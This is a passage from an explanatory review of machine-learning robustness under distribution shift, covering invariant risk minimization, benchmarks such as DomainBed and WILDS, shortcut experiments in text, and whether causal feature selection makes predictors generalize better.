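The paper assumes that in some prediction problems, the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs, anyone can generate examples efficiently without knowing the combination, and no polynomial-time algorithm can recover it. It motivates this assumption with the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Many researchers believe that problem is hard, but the paper doesn't claim that its assumption follows from that hardness.

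The proof builds the harder problem by drawing examples from such a source in each environment and adding one spurious feature, equal to the label times an environment-specific strength plus noise. Two environments are enough. The added feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the predictive combination among the remaining inputs is hard, and would be equally hard without the spurious feature. The result is therefore a limit on finding stable predictors more than on recognising spurious ones. The NP-hardness result by Gu and colleagues concerns the search for invariance more directly.

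In simulations with many nearly invariant features, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method. The simulations don't reproduce the construction in the proof, and the paper presents its barrier as a worst-case result, not a claim about typical datasets. It also lists conditions under which efficient methods succeed, such as when the spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments while those of the stable features don't.

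### Checking the assumptions first

Defenders of invariance-based methods can reply that most of these failures come from violated assumptions, because the environments were too few or too similar, or the relation assumed to be stable wasn't. Ahuja and colleagues add that when the assumptions hold and some inputs are anticausal, ordinary training is wrong however much data it has. This reply accounts well for the linear failures, but not for the failure of the practical penalty in the two-signal example, where the ideal objective could identify the stable signal from the same two environments.

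*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proposes measuring how diverse the environments are before choosing a method. This involves training an ordinary model and calculating the correlation between each feature in its last hidden layer and the label in every environment. The diversity score is the median, across features, of the difference between the highest and lowest correlation. If the score is low, the paper advises collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from the existing ones.

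On coloured MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61% when the training environments had the same colour pattern (score 0.12) and 84% when they differed strongly (score 0.45). But ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so a high score doesn't by itself favour IRM. IRM's 7-point lead with matching environments can't come from comparing colour patterns, because the patterns were the same.

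Another limitation of the score is that it measures one feature at a time, so it could be high for each of the two spurious features in the first example without showing that their sum looks stable. It would also be high if the effect of a real cause of the label, such as X2 in the example by Choraria and colleagues, changed between environments. Nobody can distinguish these cases by the score alone, but someone who knows how the data arose may be able to.

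## Do invariance-based methods beat ordinary training in experiments?

In the original coloured MNIST experiment, IRM beat ordinary training by about 50 points once the colours reversed. Claims of progress on other datasets were hard to compare because researchers used different networks and chose model settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a testbed that runs every method under the same conditions. It tests domain generalization, which means learning from several environments and then predicting in an unseen one.

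### DomainBed

The first release had seven image datasets: coloured MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Office-Home and DomainNet. Rotated MNIST shows handwritten digits at different angles. The environments in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS uses four photo collections, and Terra Incognita uses wildlife cameras at different locations.

The nine algorithms included ordinary training, IRM and group DRO, which here gives more weight to environments with larger errors. Four others (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) are designed to make the distributions of features match across environments. The remaining two were Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG, which is designed to learn how to generalize from one environment to another.

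Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy in the held-out environments for ordinary training, IRM and CORAL, the algorithm with the highest overall average. It uses the settings that did best on images set aside from the training environments.

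| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |

IRM's average is a point lower than ordinary training's, mostly because of DomainNet. No algorithm beat ordinary training's average by more than one point, whichever method was used to select the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best results found in earlier papers on four of the datasets, including Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%).

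They suspect that ordinary training did so well because of a larger network, careful tuning, more training data on Rotated MNIST, and data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random. On the photographic datasets, they cropped and flipped pictures, varied their colours and turned some grey. They see augmentation as removing features, since a network can't rely much on a property that keeps changing at random. If the augmentation happens to disrupt a spurious feature, accuracy elsewhere should improve. So this version of ordinary training had some help from a person, who decided which properties of a picture shouldn't matter.

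### Choosing a model without test data

The coloured MNIST row looks odd next to IRM's original success. The reason is how the settings were chosen. Every method has settings that training itself doesn't determine, such as the penalty strength λ in IRM. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data like the data the model will meet. In domain generalization they have no such data, so they need a substitute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three:

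- Held-out examples from the training environments. This assumes that the new environment resembles the training ones.
- Leaving out one training environment at a time, and averaging the accuracy in the environments left out. This assumes that the training environments and the new one are all draws from some common population of environments.
- Held-out examples from the test environment itself. They call this an oracle and don't accept it as a fair benchmark, since it uses information that a developer wouldn't have.

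Coloured MNIST shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a small λ gives a model that follows colour and a large λ gives one that follows shape. On held-out training images, the colour model scores 85% on average and the shape model 75%, so the first method picks the small λ and undoes the effect of the penalty. The second method also favours the small λ, because the colour model scores 80% and 90% in the environments left out. Leaving out one of two environments also means that IRM trains on only one, so there is no second environment to compare it with. In the reversed environment, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model 75%, but only the oracle can use those scores.

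The results fit this account:

| Data for choosing the settings | Coloured MNIST, ordinary training | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary training | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Left-out training environments | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

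The coloured MNIST figures are averages over three test environments, and only one of them reverses the colour pattern of both training environments. In the other two cases, the reversed environment is in the training data, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled data. Even ordinary training should then learn shape and score about 75%. If it scored 10% in the reversed environment, its average would be about 53%, close to the 52.0% in the table. By the same reasoning, IRM's 70.2% implies about 60% accuracy in the reversed environment.

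IRM's small overall lead under the oracle comes entirely from coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, ordinary training averages 70.7% and IRM averages 69.0%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. This seems fair, but such a method is hard to provide. To prefer the shape model in the example, a developer has to accept ten points less accuracy on all the available data because the colour relation might reverse. The difference between 80% and 90% is a reason to suspect colour, but it doesn't show how much the relation will change.

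Test data can leak into the comparison in other ways. Most networks in these experiments start from weights pretrained on a large image collection, which may include images similar to those in the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) looked for starting weights that leak less information about the test data and found self-supervised weights to be a good alternative. It also recommends testing each model in several environments, partly because testing in only one makes it easier to tune on the test data.

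### WILDS and later comparisons

Some of DomainBed's tasks are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network trained only on photographs should recognise cartoons, when anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2021, collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images and online comments.

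Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that the WILDS researchers tested IRM and several other methods and found no consistent advantage over standard training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) adds that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still had large performance gaps on the natural shifts in WILDS. It attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) also accept that most of the algorithms don't beat simple baselines, but criticize the usual evaluations for not showing why.

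### Accuracy on the line

One possible explanation is that the benchmarks contain few harmful shortcuts. A pattern called "accuracy on the line" supports this explanation. When researchers train many different models on the same data, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too.

The "line" appears after a transformation. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The pattern holds with slope parameter a and tolerance ε if every model f satisfies

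|Φ⁻¹(accuracy of f in-distribution) − a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy of f out-of-distribution)| ≤ ε.

For example, with a = 2 and a small ε, a model with 84% accuracy in-distribution would have about 69% out-of-distribution, and a model with 98% would have about 84%. Every model loses accuracy in the new environment, but their ranking stays the same.

If shortcuts did serious harm, a model that used them more would gain accuracy in training and lose it elsewhere. The best models in-distribution would then tend to be the worst out-of-distribution, and the slope a would be negative. Because researchers so often find a positive slope, many have taken it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. On that view, the most reliable way to improve a model for new environments is to improve it on the data at hand.

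*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found exceptions to this pattern on some real datasets after including a more diverse set of models.

### What a valid test requires

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation. They argue that many benchmarks lack any shift that makes the spurious relation harmful. On those benchmarks, a model that uses every correlation in the training data also does well in the test environment, so removing the spurious ones gives a method no advantage.

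Their condition concerns how far the spurious relation has to move. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that correlations that don't reflect causes of the label must either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio out-of-distribution.

A small example shows why a change alone isn't enough. Suppose a stable and a spurious feature each equal the label (+1 or −1) times a strength, plus independent normal noise with variance 1. In training, the stable feature has strength 1, the spurious one has strength 2, and both labels are equally common. The best rule in training gives the features weights of 1 and 2, respectively. If the spurious strength becomes s in testing, this rule's accuracy is Φ((1 + 2s)/√5), while the stable feature alone always gives Φ(1), or 84%.

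| Spurious strength in the test environment | Rule that uses both features | Stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 99% | 84% |
| 1 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.62 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 67% | 84% |
| −2 | 9% | 84% |

In the second row, the spurious feature is only half as strong as before, but the model that uses it still scores seven points higher than the one that doesn't. A benchmark with this shift would favour ordinary training and show accuracy on the line. The model that uses the spurious feature scores lower only when the feature's strength falls below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

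Salaudeen and colleagues show that, when their conditions hold, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Finding one is therefore a quick way to rule out a benchmark as a test of this kind. A low correlation is weaker evidence that a benchmark is suitable, since it can have other causes, such as a set of models that hardly differ.

They audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They list only a few datasets as well specified, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find more. Coloured MNIST meets the condition when the reversed environment is held out, because its designers built in the reversal. However, the choice of training environments also matters. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added another training environment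 in which colour mostly indicated the wrong label, the worst accuracy across environments came much closer to the median.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case where the right test would matter. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can score well on these images but miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. The article also reports that spurious correlations are a concern in Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million comments from news sites.

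Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that in every DomainBed dataset except coloured MNIST, the environment changes the pictures but probably not which label belongs to which picture. That is close to covariate shift, where the work of Ahuja and colleagues suggests IRM has no theoretical advantage. Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets where the environment affects the relation between picture and label. It is also the only one where IRM had a large lead, and only with oracle selection.

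Salaudeen and colleagues make a convincing argument about what these benchmarks can test, but it doesn't show that harmful shifts are common. A dataset chosen for its reversed correlations provides little evidence of how often correlations reverse in hospitals or on websites. The ordinary benchmarks are still relevant to someone deciding whether to use IRM if they expect shifts as mild as those in the benchmarks.

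### Failures hidden in the average

Averages can also hide a harmful shift that is already in the data. Suppose two models have in-distribution accuracies of 80% and 90%, and both are tested on 1,000 pictures. On 700 of them, the first model gets 560 right and the second gets 665. On the other 300, the first gets 180 right and the second gets 120. The second model has the higher overall accuracy, 78.5% compared with 74%, but its accuracy on those 300 pictures is 40%, compared with 60% for the first model.

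Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without any description of the examples. It works in three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which out-of-distribution examples it gets right.
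2. Fix the size of the subset. Give every out-of-distribution example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent so that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples correlate as negatively as possible.
3. Check the correlation on the chosen subset with models that played no part in the selection.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

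| Dataset | Full test set | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-rays are the most striking case and the only one where the subset exceeds half the test set. The models classified images by whether they showed any abnormal finding. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across the full set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. Models that were more accurate overall were less accurate on patients with certain pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart). In PACS, by contrast,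 the method selected few images.

Because the method searches for a negative correlation, it might find one in any data, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the chosen subsets aren't simply the hardest examples. The pattern also held, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and those used for checking came from different architecture families.

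Wrong labels could still explain the negative correlation in some of the smaller subsets. In a two-class task, a model that recognises the true class more often will match wrong labels less often. But assuming models improve equally at recognising the true class in correctly and wrongly labelled examples, more than half of a subset's labels would have to be wrong to reverse the trend. For the chest X-rays, that would be more than 27,500 images, over a third of the test set, which seems too many for careless labelling alone.

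It is harder to establish what the models rely on. The pictures selected from Terra Incognita include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while centred bobcats in daylight were among those left out. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language and vision models to describe how the subsets differed, but the answers weren't reliable. One description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, mentioned X-rays. A negative correlation is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't show what the shortcut is. The preprint's abstract says the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of example, while the published version says only that it "can be" one.

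These results make accuracy on the line weaker evidence that harmful shortcuts are absent. They don't show that IRM or a similar method would do better on the subsets, because the experiments compared in-distribution with out-of-distribution accuracy and did not compare training objectives.

### Reversed shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues did compare the objectives in text classification, under shifts that clearly meet the condition for a valid test. They used Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB film descriptions (romance or thriller). They regard the first two tasks as causal, because the text determines the label, and the third as anticausal, because a film's genre shapes its description.

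On each dataset they created a shortcut in three ways:

- For a label-generated shortcut, they inserted a word associated with the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
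- For selection bias, they inserted nothing and kept mostly examples that fitted a pattern, such as long descriptions of romances and short ones of thrillers. These made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

In the test data, every shortcut pointed to the wrong label. All the models used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. Training left DistilBERT unchanged and adjusted only a linear classifier that took those numbers as input. Ordinary training and IRM therefore adjusted the same weights and differed only in their objective.

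| Shortcut and dataset | In-distribution, ordinary | In-distribution, IRM | Out-of-distribution, ordinary | Out-of-distribution, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
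| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias, Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection bias, AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection bias, IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points out-of-distribution in all nine settings and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in-distribution, so its out-of-distribution gains weren't limited to shortcuts with one particular origin. In the anticausal data, romances and thrillers were equally common in every environment, so those experiments didn't test the changes in class proportions that can disrupt anticausal prediction.

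The size of the gain also depended on label noise. In the search for a good λ on AG News with label-generated shortcuts, ordinary training scored 80.7% out-of-distribution when the labels were clean, and IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3%. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ordinary training fell to 30.9% and IRM with the same λ scored 80.5%. As with the coloured digits, ordinary training relied more on the shortcut when the labels were noisier.

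The same search raises two doubts about the main results. First, Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing out-of-distribution accuracies, which is oracle selection in DomainBed's terms. This choice probably doesn't account for gains of 40 or 50 points, because they used one value for all nine settings and most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results. Second, a developer who judged by in-distribution accuracy would have preferred ordinary training in all nine settings.

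The second doubt concerns confounding. According to the text, IRM consistently beat ordinary training in the search, but in the accompanying table, ordinary training scored higher under confounding for every dataset, noise level and value of λ. On AG News without label noise, for example, it scored 87.5%, against 82.9% for IRM with λ = 100. These figures are averages over different strengths of the shortcut, so they aren't directly comparable with the main results, but they make the gains under confounding look less certain than the others.

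### Less artificial shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested shortcuts that already exist in real text, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies in which some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. They paired one profession of each kind, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual pattern in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, everyone had the less common gender for their profession. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because otherwise the professional vocabulary predicted the label too well for gender to be a useful shortcut.

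Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43.4% for ordinary training and 78.8% for IRM, and IRM was ahead on every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for very different ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%). Attorney and paralegal were the hardest to tell apart, and even IRM got only 47.1% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test with six professions, run only once, ordinary training reached 70.6% despite the reversed gender pattern. Gender seems to matter less when other words separate the professions well.

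The second test, ActorCorr, uses film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, Morgan Freeman's name replaced another actor's in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. This pairing held every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows how accuracy changed when reviews had no inserted name, the expected name or the misleading one:

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
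|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Expected name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All combined | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but less accurate on all the reviews combined. With λ = 10, its combined accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ordinary training, but a misleading name still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ordinary training. The apparent robustness at λ = 100 comes partly from averaging negative and positive reviews. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive ones by 5.1, so the classifier had started to use Sandler's name as a sign of a good review.

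The right penalty varied widely between tasks, from 10 for the best combined accuracy on the film reviews to the 1,000 used for the biographies. In a real application, the developer would have to choose the penalty without access to the reversed test data.

Even in these tests, the researchers decided how the shortcut would vary. They built pairs of environments that differed in the relation they wanted the classifier to ignore, and kept the relation between text and label the same. Data from real sources may differ in many ways at once, or barely differ in the shortcut. Freezing the encoder also simplified the problem, because a fully trained network has more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

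Earlier work on language, reviewed by Grunenwald and colleagues, suggests that the choice of environments matters a lot. Dranker and colleagues (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. IRM had limited benefits when they treated existing genres of text as the environments. It did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

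## Does explicit causal knowledge make predictors more robust?

Someone who already knows what causes the label doesn't need to compare environments to find a stable relation. They can train an ordinary model on the causes alone. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), state the guarantee behind this idea before testing it on real data. It has three conditions:

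- The inputs include every causal parent of the label.
- The mechanism that produces the label is the same at deployment as in training.
- All other changes are interventions on the inputs, which may be arbitrarily large.

The predictor built on the causal parents then has the smallest worst-case error:

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))].

θ stands for the weights of the predictor f, and Q ranges over all the distributions such interventions can produce. The supremum, sup, is the worst error across these distributions.

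The linear example shows why this holds. Suppose an intervention sets X1 to the value x1 and X2 to the value x2. The label is then x1 + N, and a predictor aX1 + bX2 has a mean squared error of

((1 − a)·x1 − b·x2)² + 10.

The causal predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0, always has an error of 10. For any other linear predictor, some choice of x1 and x2 makes the error as large as we like. The causal predictor therefore has the lowest worst-case error, however accurate the others are under ordinary conditions.

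### The price of the guarantee

Now suppose that only the variance of the noise in X2 changes, rising from 1 to v. The mean squared error of the least-squares predictor, X1/11 + 10·X2/11, becomes (10 + 100v)/121, while the error of X1 alone stays at 10. The two errors are equal when v = 12.

| Variance of the noise in X2 | Both features | X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.91 | 10 |
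| 4 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 20.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 10 |

Multiplying the noise variance by twelve raises the total variance of X2 only from 21 to 32, so its standard deviation grows by less than a quarter. Someone monitoring X2 might not find that change alarming. Whether real shifts reach the break-even point depends on the application, and the theorem doesn't help determine it.

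Reweighting X1 and X2 handles the extra noise better than dropping X2. At v = 12, weights of 12/22 on X1 and 10/22 on X2 would give an error of about 5.5, much lower than that of either predictor in the table.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for such a compromise. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, describe it as using external variables, called anchors, to trade accuracy against robustness. If the anchors are environment labels, the method fits a linear model that minimizes

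(variance of the errors within environments) + γ · (variance of the average error between environments).

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes a model whose predictions are too high in some environments and too low in others.

Suppose that X2 reads 1 too high in half of the training data and 1 too low in the other half. The best weights on X1 and X2 still add up to 1, so we only need to find the weight b on X2. The objective is

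10(1 − b)² + b²(1 + γ),

which is smallest at b = 10/(11 + γ). If X2 reads d too high at deployment, the error is 10(1 − b)² + b²(1 + d²). This is the same expression with d² in place of γ, so training with γ = 9 gives the smallest worst-case error for shifts of up to 3 in either direction.

| γ | Weight on X2 | Error with no shift | Error if X2 shifts by 3 | Error if X2 shifts by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
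| 1 (least squares) | 0.83 | 0.97 | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 5.0 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The causal predictor, in the last row, makes sense only if we expect very large shifts. To choose γ, we need some idea of how much larger the shifts will be at deployment than in training.

The protection also covers only the kinds of shift that the anchors already produce. If X2 changes sign, as it did when we introduced this example, the model with γ = 9 has an error of about 33, which is worse than always guessing zero.

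### Sixteen real prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested how well causal predictors do under shifts that occur in practice. They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift. Tables suit this question better than images because each column has a meaning, so researchers can look up what is known about its causal relation to the label.

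They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The larger set of arguably causal features also included those that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it. They applied the same strict standard to anticausal features.

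For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can increase weight. High blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance were among the anticausal features. The number of features in each set varied widely between tasks:

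| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They ran 50 trials per method to find good settings and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They then tested the chosen model on new data from those environments and from an unseen one. For diabetes, the environments were groups defined by race. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

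In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, within the margins of error. Models using the arguably causal features also outperformed those using the smaller set of causal features in every task. In seven tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

When the environment changed, the models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in seven tasks. Hospital mortality was the only task where the causal models lost less, and there they predicted the most common label for everyone.

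Most surprisingly, in all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy. On their own, the anticausal features did no better in-distribution than always predicting the most common label, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

### Causal algorithms on the same tasks

Eight of the tasks had enough training environments for methods that compare environments. Nastl and Hardt tried five such methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation (REx). None of the five improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on one of the causal feature selections in three tasks, and REx's was in four.

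Nastl and Hardt leave open whether these methods found features similar to the causal ones or just predicted poorly. They chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, which may also have worsened the results of IRM and REx. Choosing this way favours weak penalties, as it did on coloured MNIST in DomainBed.

Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none. Invariant causal prediction returned causal parents in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm (which uses independences to infer which causal arrows are missing) in four of 14, and a related algorithm called FCI in one of 14. For unemployment, PC returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which Nastl and Hardt regard as a result of unemployment, not a cause. Whenever an algorithm returned parents, a model trained on the arguably causal features performed better than one trained on those parents.

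### Mistakes in sorting the features

These results depend on how people classified the features, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check them. They removed one causal feature at a time, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each task. Only a few random subsets, all in one task, were significantly better than the full set of features.

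The random subsets are the most useful check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion about causes, but they cover small tasks better than large ones. Seven features have only 128 subsets, while 25 features have more than 33 million, so the search could easily have missed a good subset on a large task.

The exceptions came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new environment. This skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it, but the skills students find difficult may vary between environments, which would make the skill a causal parent with an unstable effect.

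They give a similar example from social science, where smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. If effects often vary like this, the second condition of the guarantee fails even when the list of causes is complete.

### Mild shifts

The shifts in these tasks may also have been too mild for the guarantee to matter. The calculation with X2 shows that a model can keep using an effect of the label until the relation becomes much noisier, and Nastl and Hardt found the same in simulations. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that most benchmarks don't disrupt spurious relations enough to make them harmful, and their argument would apply here too.

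However, the mildness of the shifts probably isn't the full explanation. In two tasks, the anticausal features predicted extremely badly on their own, which suggests that their relation to the label had changed a lot, yet they were still useful alongside the other features.

Nastl and Hardt also offer a simple reason why using all the features might work. If the environments differ only in how they weight the same population, and the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), then the same classifier is best in all of them. A flexible model trained on plenty of data would then come close to that classifier, and removing features could only hurt it.

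They conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, though they don't claim to have refuted the theory itself. They say supporters of causal methods should now provide real datasets where these methods help, and suggest predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals or hospital deaths across a change of clinical information system. Their conclusion is fair for ordinary shifts but less reassuring about rare, severe ones, because 16 tasks can't show how bad the worst case is.

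### Missing causes

Zuo and Wang responded to these findings in 2026 by examining the first condition. Real datasets rarely contain every causal parent of the label. Four survey columns, for example, certainly don't cover all the causes of diabetes. When a cause is missing, an input that doesn't affect the label can partly stand in for it.

In their example, the label has two causes, C1 and C2, but the data contain only C2 and a third variable X:

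Y = C1 + C2 + noise and X = C1 − C2 + noise.

The causes and both noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. A model that uses only C2 predicts C2 and misses the label by C1 plus noise, so its error is 2. X + C2 equals C1 plus noise, and half of that sum is the best guess of C1. A model that uses both X and C2 therefore predicts 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X, with an error of 1.5.

We can keep these weights fixed and work out the errors under different shifts:

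| Change at deployment | C2 only | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in C1, variance 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Average of X rises by 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of C1 rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

When C1 changes, the model that uses only the observed cause does far worse than the one that also uses X. X is a spurious feature because its relation to the label can change, but it provides the only information about the unobserved cause.

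Invariance-based methods don't solve this problem. If the average of C1 varies between the training environments, the average label for a given C2 varies too, and adding X as an input doesn't fully correct for this. So no set of observed inputs has an invariant relationship with the label, even though the equation for the label never changes.

This explanation fits the diabetes example well, and it also fits the finding that the larger, arguably causal sets did better than the strict ones. But nobody has a complete list of the causes for any of the tasks, so it's unclear how much of each result came from missing causes.

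### Causes and effects together

Causal knowledge can help modelers select the label's causes as inputs and identify effects of the label that are also safe to use, as long as the model includes the right additional inputs.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies diagnosis from a test result such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The disease affects the test result, and the patient's age affects both. Many published models use only the test result.

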